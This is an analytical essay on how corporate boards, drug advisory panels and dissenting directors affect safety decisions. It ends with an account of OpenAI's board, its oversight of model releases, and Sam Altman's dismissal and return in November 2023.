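Going from no women directors to at least one was associated with class I recalls starting 28 days sooner, a 35% reduction, which implies a fall from about 80 days to 52. It was also associated with a 120% increase in class III recalls, or 12 more per company. When women's share of the board rose by about ten percentage points, roughly one more woman on a board of ten, class I recalls started 16 days sooner and class III recalls rose by 30%.

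Firms with one woman on the board made more class III recalls than firms with all-male boards, but they were no faster to make class I recalls. Firms with two women on the board made class I recalls faster, and those with three were faster still.

### How a board can affect a recall without voting on it

Directors rarely order a recall themselves. A committee of managers usually investigates the defect and reports its findings to the board. The researchers therefore think directors influence recalls through the expectations they set for managers.

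In *A lifesaving reason to have more women on boards*, Friedman describes the researchers' interviews with managers at two large companies. At one, the recall committee had three days to prove that a recall was unnecessary, or the recall went ahead. The board had set this expectation, and its women directors were especially concerned about customers' safety. At the other company, the committee had to prove that a recall was absolutely necessary and had no deadline. Male directors there often asked who would be fired after a recall, and how soon.

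Pay can have a similar effect. Citeline's *Want To Make Faster Class I Recall Decisions?* quotes the researchers describing a manufacturing manager whose board approved an annual bonus of up to $30,000, about a quarter of his pay, if his product line had no recalls.

An AI company's board could influence launches in the same way. It could require staff to show that a model is safe before releasing it, or let them release any model that nobody has shown to be dangerous. It could also decide whether managers lose a bonus when a launch slips. Any of these choices might affect dozens of releases without directors voting on any of them. But two interviews can't show that women directors were the reason these companies had different rules.

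### One woman or several

Wowak told Citeline that there may be "safety in numbers", since a lone woman might not feel comfortable speaking up, or might find that nobody supports her when she does. *Better Gender Balance in the Boardroom Linked to More Responsive Recall Decisions* (INFORMS, 2021) adds that severe recalls are costlier for the company, so one voice may not be enough to make them happen sooner. Delaying a major AI model is also costly, which suggests that a lone dissenter would have a similar problem.

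Other researchers put the "critical mass" at three women, or about 30% of the board. *Board gender diversity and emissions performance* (2025) cites several of them but notes that there is little evidence on where the threshold lies for environmental performance. The recall study doesn't establish the threshold either, because an estimate for boards with one woman may be too imprecise to detect a modest effect, and boards with several women also tend to differ from other boards in size and independence.

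The positions women hold on a board may matter as much as their number. Wowak, Son and Post studied workplace accidents at 266 companies from 2002 to 2011. Roddel (2025), in *Corporate boards with more women in positions of power*, reports that companies with more women directors had fewer accidents, and that the link was stronger where women held powerful positions on important committees. The researchers found the same pattern for directors from racial and ethnic minorities. A company that appoints a woman or minority director but keeps them off the safety committee may therefore lose much of the benefit.

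### What else could explain the recalls

In *Adding women to corporate boards improves decisions about medical product safety*, an article about the recall findings, Post, Ketchen and colleagues (2020) acknowledged that they didn't know for sure why adding women changed recalls.

A new chief executive who takes safety more seriously might both speed up recalls and recruit women to the board, and comparing the same company over time wouldn't rule this out. Wowak and colleagues ran further checks, including one for whether recalls affected the appointment of women, but these checks can't exclude every alternative explanation.

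Even if the new directors did cause the change, their sex may not have been the reason. Wowak told Citeline that women often reach boards from outside business, for example through community work or philanthropy, and so may think more about customers. The study did not control for directors' careers. A man with the same background might have had the same effect, in which case a company forming a safety board should look for that background.

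Post and colleagues also suggest that men may become more cautious when they expect women colleagues to be cautious. The women would then affect the decision without supplying information or winning an argument.

### Steadier boards and more erratic ones

Most studies of diverse boards measure company performance. Fewer look at financial risk, and they disagree about whether diversity raises or lowers it. Some theories predict that diverse groups make moderate decisions, because an extreme proposal has to satisfy people with different views. Others, based on the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on voting, predict erratic decisions.

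Suppose three directors can launch a model, restrict it to a few users, or delay it. They rank the options as follows:

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Launch | Restrict | Delay |
| B | Restrict | Delay | Launch |
| C | Delay | Launch | Restrict |

A majority of the three directors prefers launching to restricting, a majority prefers restricting to delaying, and a majority prefers delaying to launching. If the board votes first between launching and restricting, and then between the winner and delaying, it will delay. If it votes first between restricting and delaying, and then between the winner and launching, it will launch. The order of the votes can therefore change the decision, which could not happen if all three directors ranked the options identically.

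Bernile, Bhagwat and Yonker (2018), in *Board Diversity, Firm Risk, and Corporate Policies*, found evidence that diverse boards make more moderate decisions. They measured diversity with an index that combined sex, age, ethnicity, education, financial expertise and experience on other boards. Companies with more diverse boards had less volatile share prices, less debt and more stable policies. They also spent more on research and produced more patents per dollar spent.

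Giannetti and Zhao (2018), in *Board Ancestral Diversity and Firm Performance Volatility*, found the opposite for diversity of ancestry, which they inferred from directors' surnames. Companies whose directors had more varied ancestry had more patents, but their share prices and earnings were more volatile. These companies didn't borrow more and, if anything, held more cash, but they changed strategy more and their acquisitions had more variable results. Their boards also met more often, which may be a sign that they had difficulty reaching decisions. Disagreement over values can even break up a body, as it did with Google's council in 2019.

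Both studies covered large, medium and small listed American companies outside finance from 1996 to 2014, so differences in the companies are unlikely to explain the conflict. It more likely comes from differences in what the researchers measured. Giannetti and Zhao measured the chance that two directors picked at random have different ancestries. For a board with four directors of British ancestry, three of German and three of Italian, that chance is 0.66. Bernile and colleagues used five broad ethnic categories, under which the same board would have no ethnic diversity.

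The two studies agree more about training and experience. In a 2016 working paper, Bernile and colleagues split their index in two and tried to correct for selection. They found that diversity of education, expertise and board experience significantly reduced volatility, but diversity of sex, age and ethnicity did not. Giannetti and Zhao likewise found that diversity of industry experience tended to go with lower volatility, though not always significantly.

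The studies' methods also make the disagreement look larger than it is:

| Study | Ordinary comparison | After correcting for selection |
|---|---|---|
| Bernile and colleagues | Volatility lower by about 3% of a standard deviation | Lower by about one standard deviation |
| Giannetti and Zhao | Volatility higher by about 2% of a standard deviation | Higher by over 40% of a standard deviation |

(Each figure is for a one-standard-deviation increase in diversity.)

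To correct for selection, both teams looked for a factor that affects who joins a board but that the company doesn't choose for that purpose. Bernile and colleagues used the diversity of potential directors who live a nonstop flight from headquarters, since directors prefer boards that are easy to reach. Giannetti and Zhao used the ancestry of people living in the headquarters' county.

In both studies, a pool of people that was one standard deviation more diverse made the board only about 5% of a standard deviation more diverse, so the method multiplies the pool's effect by about twenty to estimate the effect of a full standard deviation of board diversity. Suppose that flights to diverse cities also bring a company a wider range of customers, and that this lowers volatility by one percentage point. The estimate would wrongly show board diversity lowering it by 20 points. The smaller figures,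 which differ very little from each other, are therefore safer to rely on, even though they don't correct for selection as fully.

Bernile and colleagues also found that diversity reduced volatility less on boards where many directors had joined under the current chief executive and so, despite their differences, may have owed their seats to the same person.

### Whether women directors avoid risk

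In *Women on board*, Sila, Gonzalez and Hagendorff (2016) tested the common belief that women directors make companies more cautious. Among the 1,960 American companies they studied from 1996 to 2010, those with more women directors had less volatile share prices, which at first seemed to support the belief.

The link disappeared when the researchers accounted for lasting differences between companies and for the effect of past risk on appointments. After this correction, raising women's share of the board by ten percentage points changed a company's beta, a measure of how strongly its shares move with the market, by 0.003, compared with an average beta of 1.28. The original link came mostly from company characteristics they couldn't observe, possibly including corporate culture. The result still depends on the assumption that they accounted for everything that changes over time and affects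 both risk and appointments.

Selection can also hide a benefit. *No Women No Innovation?* (2026), a study of small and medium-sized companies, found that those with more women directors did worse on one kind of innovation in an ordinary comparison but better after a correction for selection. The paper's explanation for the reversal is that struggling companies are more likely to appoint women.

Another way to test the belief is to ask directors. Adams and Funk (2011), in *Beyond the Glass Ceiling*, surveyed every director and chief executive of Sweden's listed companies who lived in the country in 2005, and 628 replied. The women were slightly more willing to take risks than the men, although women in the general population are usually less willing. People who dislike risk or competition may be less likely to seek a board seat, and male directors may prefer women who think as they do.

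But the women in the survey also cared more than the men about other people's welfare, and less about power and achievement. This could explain how women directors might speed up recalls without making share prices steadier. A recall protects patients but costs the company money and damages its reputation, so a director who mainly feared financial loss might want to delay it, while one who tolerated financial risk but worried about patients would want it to start at once. A company that wants a cautious safety board should therefore ask candidates how they would weigh harm to outsiders, since neither their sex nor their general appetite for risk is a good guide to this.

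### Norway's quota

Norway provided the best-known natural experiment. In 2003, when women held about 9% of board seats at listed companies, it passed a law requiring those companies to reach 40% by 2008. Companies with no women directors had to change their boards more than companies that already had some, regardless of their own plans.

Ahern and Dittmar (2012) compared these companies and found that share prices fell when the government announced the law, and that companies forced to make larger changes to their boards lost more value in the following years. The new boards were younger and less experienced, and the companies borrowed more and made more acquisitions. Ahern and Dittmar did not attribute the losses to the new directors' sex. The law had changed boards' experience at the same time as their sex makeup, so even this natural experiment couldn't isolate the effect of demographic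 diversity.

Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn re-examined the quota in 2022 and found no statistically significant effect on companies' value. One problem with the earlier result was that share prices in the same country tend to move together. If the oil price drops on the day of an announcement, a hundred Norwegian companies may lose value at once, but their losses are closer to one piece of evidence than a hundred. A test that treats each company as independent will underestimate the chance that the fall was a coincidence.

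There is less evidence on how the quota affected decisions. Sila and colleagues note that Matsa and Miller, unlike Ahern and Dittmar, found no change in borrowing. Matsa and Miller also found that companies subject to the quota laid off fewer workers than similar companies elsewhere. This is some evidence that the new boards gave more weight to people other than shareholders, although decisions about layoffs are very different from decisions about product safety.

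Results were also mixed in Pakistan, where the Companies Act of 2017 brought more women onto boards. In *Gender diversity in corporate boards and firm risk-taking*, Shakeel and Khawaja found that borrowing and earnings volatility fell afterwards, but the share-price volatility specific to each company did not change significantly.

### Pooled results and missing studies

*Board gender diversity, firm risk, and the intermediate mechanisms*, a meta-analysis, concluded that women directors reduce the risk of losses linked to poor transparency without discouraging investment in growth. Pooling studies can show whether a finding holds up beyond a few well-known papers, but it doesn't remove selection bias. If cautious companies appoint more women, pooling many studies that ignore this will give a precise but biased estimate of how women directors affect risk.

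Pooled results can also mislead if researchers and journals leave disappointing findings unpublished. Hozova, Havranek and Irsova (2026), in *Do Female Directors Raise ESG Ratings?*, checked for this in 533 estimates from 106 studies. ESG ratings are scores out of 100 that outside firms give companies for their environmental, social and governance performance. On average, the studies implied that adding one woman to a board of ten would raise the company's rating by 2.8 points. After Hozova and colleagues corrected for unpublished findings, the estimated effect was between 0.8 and 1.7 points. It was larger in the Middle East and negative in the Southeast Asian markets they examined. They judged that only 98 of the 533 estimates dealt properly with selection.

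A rating is also an outsider's opinion of a company and may not match how the company behaves. The recall study instead measured what companies did about dangerous products. But it was the first study of women directors and recalls, and striking early results often shrink when other researchers repeat the work, so the true effect may well be smaller than 28 days.

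## What minutes and recorded votes show about dissent

Outsiders know much of what Boeing's directors discussed only because shareholders obtained the board's minutes for their lawsuit. Economists rarely get to read such records, but *What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) analyses the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake.

### A year of board minutes

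The companies had between a few dozen and more than 10,000 employees, and their minutes included everything, even sensitive material. A summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research (2012), an American research organisation, counts 155 board meetings, 247 committee meetings and 2,459 decisions or updates.

About two-thirds of the issues concerned supervising managers rather than running the business. On 99% of issues the directors saw only one option, and they disagreed with the chief executive just 2.5% of the time. (That is the published figure. The 2011 working paper gave 3.3%.)

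Directors still asked for more information or a later update on 8% of issues, and took an initiative of their own on 8.1%. Meetings covered about six issues on average, so directors did at least one of these things, or declined to vote with the chief executive, at 63% of meetings.

A safety committee that has never voted down a launch may still affect launches by sending managers away to answer questions. If directors see only a proposal to launch a model, they won't consider a narrower release unless one of them thinks to suggest it, and that may take someone who understands the product.

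Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach reported in a summary of their working paper that larger boards were more likely to ask for information and less likely to vote unanimously or accept the chief executive's proposal. They suggested that a chief executive finds it harder to win over a large board before the meeting. The study covered only eleven companies, though, so these differences could be due to something other than board size, such as how complicated the business was.

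Four chief executives left these companies during the study. The board had clearly forced out at least two of them, which could not be learned from public information. Government-controlled companies may not be typical, since the state appoints their directors and usually pays them less. But Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach argue that directors interviewed, mostly at listed American companies, describe boards that work in much the same way.

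### Chinese directors who voted no

Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to disclose how their independent directors vote. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) covers all 859 proposals up to 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. Dissent occurred at roughly 0.6% of board meetings, and only 5.9% of independent directors ever dissented. More than two-thirds of the contested proposals had a single dissenter.

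Because the votes are recorded by name, the researchers could compare a director who objected with colleagues on the same board who approved the same proposal. This largely avoids the selection problem. The method works only for proposals that split the independent directors, and on those a director objected 34% of the time.

A director's profession made a large difference. Lawyers were the most likely to object, and heads of other companies were the least likely. Lawyers' odds of objecting were about twice those of a mixed group that included consultants, engineers and retired people. Doubling the odds would raise an average director's chance of objecting from 34% to about 51%. Jiang and his co-authors suspect that lawyers know more about their legal liability and have more to lose from it, while chief executives sympathise with other chief executives. If so, these professions affect what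 directors want or fear as well as what they know.

Directors objected more often if they were younger, had more press coverage or held more seats on other boards. They objected less often if they had a social tie to the chairman, chief executive or controlling owner, such as a shared home town or former employer. This is more direct evidence on social independence than Hwang and Kim had, because it concerns votes rather than pay.

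Chinese independent directors can serve at most two three-year terms at a company. Those in their first term were about 5 percentage points less likely to object than those in their second, who could not be reappointed. First-term directors had reason to be cautious, since companies reappointed 45% of dissenters compared with 56% of other directors. A safety board could reduce this pressure by giving members a single long term.

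The researchers did not find the difference between first and second terms when they compared directors across companies. They attribute this to managers avoiding bringing dubious proposals to directors who are ready to object, so voting records do not show all of those directors' influence.

The boards passed 92% of the contested proposals, which is unsurprising when independent directors often hold only about a third of the seats. But outsiders reacted to the dissent. Newspapers wrote more about the company, its share price fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average, banks lent it less, and the securities regulator almost always opened an investigation. They could react only because the dissent was disclosed. A director who objects at an AI company with confidential proceedings can't alert any of these outsiders without breaking confidence.

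About 10.7% of directors who dissented left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of other directors. But over the next three years, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than the colleagues who had voted yes. When regulators punished a company for misconduct, directors who had dissented were also less likely to be penalised.

Ma and Khanna (2015) found in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* that directors were more likely to dissent after the chair who appointed them had left, or in the 60 days before either the chair or the director left. In their 2013 draft, 27% of dissents fell within those last 60 days, which made up 4% of the average director's time on the board. Dissent was almost nine times as frequent in that period as in the rest of a director's tenure.

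Ma and Khanna conclude that directors hold back out of gratitude to the person who gave them the seat, and speak up when that relationship ends. In some cases, a serious quarrel may instead have caused both the objection and the departure. That explanation is less convincing for directors who objected only after the person who appointed them had left.

The two research teams disagree about what happens to dissenters. Ma and Khanna found in a draft paper that dissenters were more likely to stop being directors altogether, at an estimated cost of more than 10% of their annual income. They also found no significant tendency for lawyers to dissent more. The data may partly explain the conflict. According to Jiang and colleagues, Ma and Khanna used joint opinions from all of a board's independent directors, which can't show how individuals differ, but Khanna and Ma's 2013 summary describes the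 data as covering individual directors. Jiang's evidence on careers seems stronger because it compares people who sat on the same board, but it doesn't guarantee that a dissenting director will be rewarded.

Directors can also start voting differently while the board's makeup stays the same. *Directors’ Incentives from Potential Penalties*, another study of Chinese votes, found that directors were more likely to oppose management after regulators penalised a fellow director in their network for negligence. The effect lasted a long time and was stronger when the two directors shared personal characteristics.

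### Outside experts on drug panels

Corporate directors vote mostly on investments, accounts and appointments. The best source of recorded votes on whether a product is safe enough to sell is the FDA, the American drug regulator. The FDA sometimes consults an advisory committee before it decides on a medicine. The committee is made up mostly of doctors and researchers from outside the agency, usually with one patient representative and one consumer representative. Its members hear the evidence and vote in public, for example on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but the FDA doesn't have to follow the result.

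On both the FDA's advisory panels and an AI company's advisory council, outside experts judge a product largely on evidence from its maker, and then someone else decides. But the FDA doesn't profit from the drugs it approves, so an AI company's chief executive has a stronger reason than the FDA to reject unwelcome advice about a model.

Many panel members have worked for drug companies. Pham-Kanter (2014) examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only financial tie was to the company seeking approval (the sponsor) had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. For members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone, the odds were about five times as high as for members with no ties. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors voted much like those with none.

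If a member with no ties votes in favour 60% of the time, a member with an exclusive tie to the sponsor would do so 69% of the time, and a member who sits on the sponsor's advisory board would do so 88% of the time.

Financial ties may not be what causes favourable votes, since a company is likely to seek out experts who already think well of its products, and an expert whom several rivals hire may just be in demand. Whatever the cause, a rule that treats all financial ties alike would exclude some members whose votes show no bias, and it would not single out the tie that best predicts a favourable vote. Consulting was the most common conflict, at 34% of those reported, followed by ownership interests at 25%, according to the Milbank Memorial Fund's press release on the study.

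*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) tested whether members with conflicts of interest had changed any panel's recommendation. The study covered 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting member declared a conflict at 73% of them, but members very rarely had to stay away because of one. The researchers recounted the votes on individual drugs without the conflicted members. The margin became less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings, became more favourable at 8 and stayed the same at 4, but the outcome did not change at any of these meetings.

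The 31 meetings are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. If a panel supports a drug by 12 votes to 0 and three members have conflicts, excluding their votes cuts the margin from 12 to 9, even though nobody disagreed. Up to half of the votes in these comparisons were unanimously in favour.

Unanimity also depends on voting procedure. Members voted in turn in those years and could hear their colleagues' votes. In 2007 the FDA switched to simultaneous voting, and unanimous votes became less common. Recounting more recent votes without the conflicted members might therefore change some outcomes.

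Lurie and colleagues found a link between votes and ties to competitors, but not between votes and ties to the sponsor, which is nearly the reverse of Pham-Kanter's result. However, they had only 11 meetings they could use to test sponsor ties, so Pham-Kanter's result is more reliable because her sample was much larger.

*Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a different test that compared panels' recommendations with investors' expectations. Panels with members who had conflicts of interest made up most of the sample but produced fewer than half of the unexpected recommendations. This doesn't rule out bias, because investors who knew about the conflicts could have factored them into their expectations.

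At one meeting outside Lurie's sample, conflicted members' votes did change the panel's recommendations. In 2005 a panel considered the heart risks of three related painkillers, Celebrex, Bextra and Vioxx. Members who had taken consulting fees from the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favour of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. Without the conflicted members, the panel would have recommended keeping Bextra and Vioxx off the market. Both drugs still ended up off the market. The FDA asked Pfizer to withdraw Bextra a few weeks later, and Merck never brought back Vioxx, which it had already withdrawn.

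Conflict rules can also overlook indirect ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, looked at the charities and advocacy groups that panels' lay members belonged to. At 38% of meetings between 2013 and 2022, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group that received drug-company money, and at 11% of meetings the money came from the sponsor. They did not test whether these members voted differently. AI companies also fund research centres and campaign groups, so a council member with no payments to declare could still depend indirectly on a company's money.

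### From one vote to the final decision

In *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 88 meetings. Half of the members were permanent, and the FDA had added the other half for a specific meeting because of their expertise. Chaudhry and colleagues worked out what each half would have recommended by itself. This gives a better indication of what a panel of different people would have recommended, which removing members and recounting the votes doesn't show.

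In 18 of the 88 meetings, or about a fifth, the FDA's later action matched the recommendation of one half of the panel but not the other. The two halves had therefore reached different results, counting ties, after hearing the same evidence. Half a panel is only seven or eight people, so chance can tip its majority more easily than a full panel's. Still, this is unusually direct evidence that a different set of plausible experts would sometimes give different advice.

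Changing one member usually does much less. Suppose each member of a 15-person panel, the typical size, independently has a 60% chance of supporting a drug. Replacing one of them with someone from the sponsor's advisory board raises the chance of a yes vote from that seat by 28 percentage points. That vote decides the outcome only when the other 14 members split evenly, which happens 16% of the time, so the chance of a favourable majority rises by only 4.4 percentage points.

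The effect on the FDA's decision is smaller again. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, followed what happened after panels voted on new drugs between 2010 and 2021:

| Panel's vote on a new drug | Approved within one year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
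| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The last column leaves out eight votes that a later panel vote replaced.)

Approval within a year was 73 percentage points more common after a favourable vote. Even if the votes caused all of that difference, the new member would raise the chance of approval within a year by only 3.2 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because the FDA reads the same evidence as the panel and would often have reached the same decision alone. Daval and colleagues add that the FDA might set up a panel in a way that favours the decision it already wants.

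A third of the drugs that FDA panels voted against had reached the market by late 2022. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, approval came a median of 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. New evidence may have justified some of the late approvals, but the FDA seldom called the panel back to consider it. A safety board that advised against a launch could lose its influence in the same way if the company ran more tests and then launched without consulting the board again.

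Outvoted members may still affect whether the majority's advice is followed. RAPS, a professional association for drug and device regulation, quotes the lead researcher of an earlier study as saying that the FDA was more likely to depart from a panel's advice when the panel was divided. The same study covered 27 meetings about safety measures, such as new warnings or withdrawing a drug. In 12 of these cases, the FDA did less within a year than the panel advised. Daval and colleagues, who studied later meetings and allowed more time, found that the FDA eventually followed 23 of 26 votes on safety measures. Advice to restrict a product already on sale may take longer to have an effect, and an AI model could cause harm in the meantime.

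### The approval of aducanumab

The FDA's best-known departure from a panel's advice concerned aducanumab, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, sold as Aduhelm. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis found a benefit in one trial but not the other. In November 2020 the FDA asked its panel whether the more favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

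The FDA approved aducanumab in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which lets a company rely on a measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The drug reduced deposits of the protein amyloid in the brain, and the FDA accepted this as such a measure. It had not asked the panel to vote on whether the reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* attributes part of the outrage that followed to the FDA overruling its advisers, which it rarely did.

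Three members of the panel resigned within days, but the approval stood. One of the three was Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard Medical School professor who later worked with Daval on the study of how often the FDA follows its panels.

The panel's makeup made almost no difference to this decision. Six of the eleven members would have had to change their votes to produce a majority in favour, and the FDA approved the drug without that majority. A more sceptical panel could hardly have voted more clearly against the drug. The FDA also chose the question the panel voted on, then approved the drug on different grounds.

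But the vote was public, so doctors and insurers could take it into account. In 2022 Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, restricted coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and in 2024 Biogen announced it would stop selling it. Medicare made its own assessment of the evidence, so the panel's vote can't fully explain what happened. But like the Chinese directors' dissents, the vote gave outsiders a reason to look more closely.

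The FDA can also avoid an unfavourable vote by not holding one. The share of newly approved drugs that had first gone to a panel fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021 (Craven, 2022, *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*). In 2025 the agency held only seven panel meetings and went against the advice three times, a rate of 43%, up from 16% between 2020 and 2024 (McKenzie, 2026, *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*). An AI company that decides when to consult its advisory council has the same option.

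## OpenAI's board up to the events of November 2023

In 2023, OpenAI's board of directors controlled the whole company, and its decisions were legally binding, unlike the advice of the FDA's panels. Half of the directors had no job at OpenAI. That November, the board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days, Altman was on his way back and most of the directors were leaving.

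OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and later set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled both. A nonprofit has no owners, so no stockholders could vote the directors out, and the directors filled vacancies on the board themselves. Even Microsoft, which agreed to invest $10 billion in 2023, had no seat on it. According to Piedmont Exedra, the law professor David Schizer testified that such a board owes its loyalty to the nonprofit's mission and may dismiss a chief executive who isn't advancing it.

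Schizer was a paid expert witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which is also the source of much of what outsiders know about this board. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competitor, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Former directors and executives gave sworn testimony, and Musk's lawyers had an interest in presenting the most damaging parts of it. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that in May 2026 the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled the directors.

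### From nine directors to six

The board had nine members at the start of 2023. The investor Reid Hoffman, the technology executive Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left during the year, and nobody replaced them.

| Remaining director | Main job | Most relevant expertise | Voted to dismiss Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | Building and funding start-ups | No |
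| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | Software engineering | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Machine learning, technical AI safety | Yes |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Running a technology company | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Technology business | Yes |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at a Georgetown University research centre | AI policy, catastrophic risk | Yes |

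D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner were the formally independent directors. Sutskever, the member who knew most about technical AI safety, was an employee under Altman. Toner had previously worked for Open Philanthropy, a funder with links to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI catastrophes. Some people at OpenAI distrusted her because of this background.

Zilis had close personal ties to Musk, who had left the board in 2018. She had worked for several of his companies and had twins with him in 2021, which she disclosed to Altman and Brockman only in July 2022, when a news outlet was about to report it. The board let her stay. She also considered Altman a friend. She testified that she had a bad feeling about a proposed energy deal with Helion, a fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest (Local News Matters, 2026). The two men had followed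 the usual conflict rules by disclosing their interest and not voting on the deal.

The six remaining directors could not agree on whom to appoint. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, counted five of the original nine directors as loyal to Altman, not including Sutskever, and thought Altman had made a mistake by letting three allies leave without replacing them. Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until a majority of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

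Altman also appears to have tried to remove Toner from the board. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards, and Altman complained to her about it because regulators were investigating the company. Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave. McCauley had said no such thing, according to reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal that Mowshowitz summarizes. The board had six directors, so one more departure could have decided who controlled the company.

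### What the directors knew about releases

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified at trial that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter. She said she was used to the board not being told much, and had concluded that Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role" (Lopatto, The Verge, 2026). Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without any communication with directors (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust among top executives*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

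Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, have played down this omission. They wrote in The Economist in 2024 that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, and that it ran on GPT-3.5, a model already available for more than eight months. Few people at the company expected it to become so popular. The directors might well have allowed the launch if they had known about it, but because they didn't know, they couldn't ask about its risks or suggest a smaller trial.

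OpenAI and Microsoft jointly ran the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases. In its response to the UK AI Safety Summit, Microsoft (2023) said that they had established the board's processes in 2021, and that models reaching certain capability thresholds would be reviewed before their first release or later deployment. Both companies stood to gain from launching the models they were reviewing. Toner testified that the reviews became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, but when deposed she still worried that the board was fragile.

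The directors depended on Altman to tell them what this body had decided. In the winter of 2022, he told them it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting.

Microsoft also tested a version of GPT-4 in India without the Deployment Safety Board's approval. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* relays the Journal's account that an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting where Altman hadn't mentioned it. TechCrunch reported the testimony of Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. She said the model did not present a huge risk, but she objected to the precedent because the company would need reliable safety procedures when its models became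 more powerful.

In 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson gave a partly different account of the Indian trials, telling Semafor for *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot Sydney* that the company had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models. This is consistent with the later account, since Microsoft could have switched to GPT-4 during the trials.

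The evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023, is less consistent. Toner testified that OpenAI released it without a Deployment Safety Board review, and that Altman told the directors it didn't need one. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the review. Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth. OpenAI's lead lawyer had also denied giving that advice. But according to AI Directory's *Mira Murati says Sam Altman misled OpenAI safety review*, Murati said she sent the model through the safety board anyway. If so, Toner was mistaken about the missing review, though Altman may still have misrepresented the lawyers' advice.

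Altman rejects the broader charge of dishonesty. When Musk's lawyer asked him at the trial whether he was completely trustworthy, Altman replied, "I believe so," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

These disputes mostly concern whether management told the directors the truth. The former directors did not describe management forcing through a launch they had tried to stop, so it is hard to say how they would have voted on any particular model if they had received good information in time.

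### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

Sutskever prepared a 52-page memo about Altman's conduct, which included screenshots he got from Murati. Altman didn't see the memo. Sutskever confirmed under oath, in the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, that he sent it only to the independent directors.

On 17 November 2023, the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned from the company in protest.

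The board made Murati interim chief executive. She had supplied some of the evidence against Altman, but she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. Mowshowitz says the directors kept quiet largely to protect her as a source, and didn't tell even her why they had acted. Murati soon moved to rehire Altman. She later testified that she had feared OpenAI would fall apart.

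Most employees threatened to resign unless Altman returned. The threat was credible because Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else who left. McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to describe the dismissal as "an evil coup." Some employees might also have wanted Altman back for financial reasons, even if they had no strong opinion of him. OpenAI had been arranging for employees to sell some of their shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and a mass departure would have endangered the sale.

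During the crisis, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that the other directors were much more supportive of the idea than he was, and that Toner had suggested it. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner publicly denied both claims.

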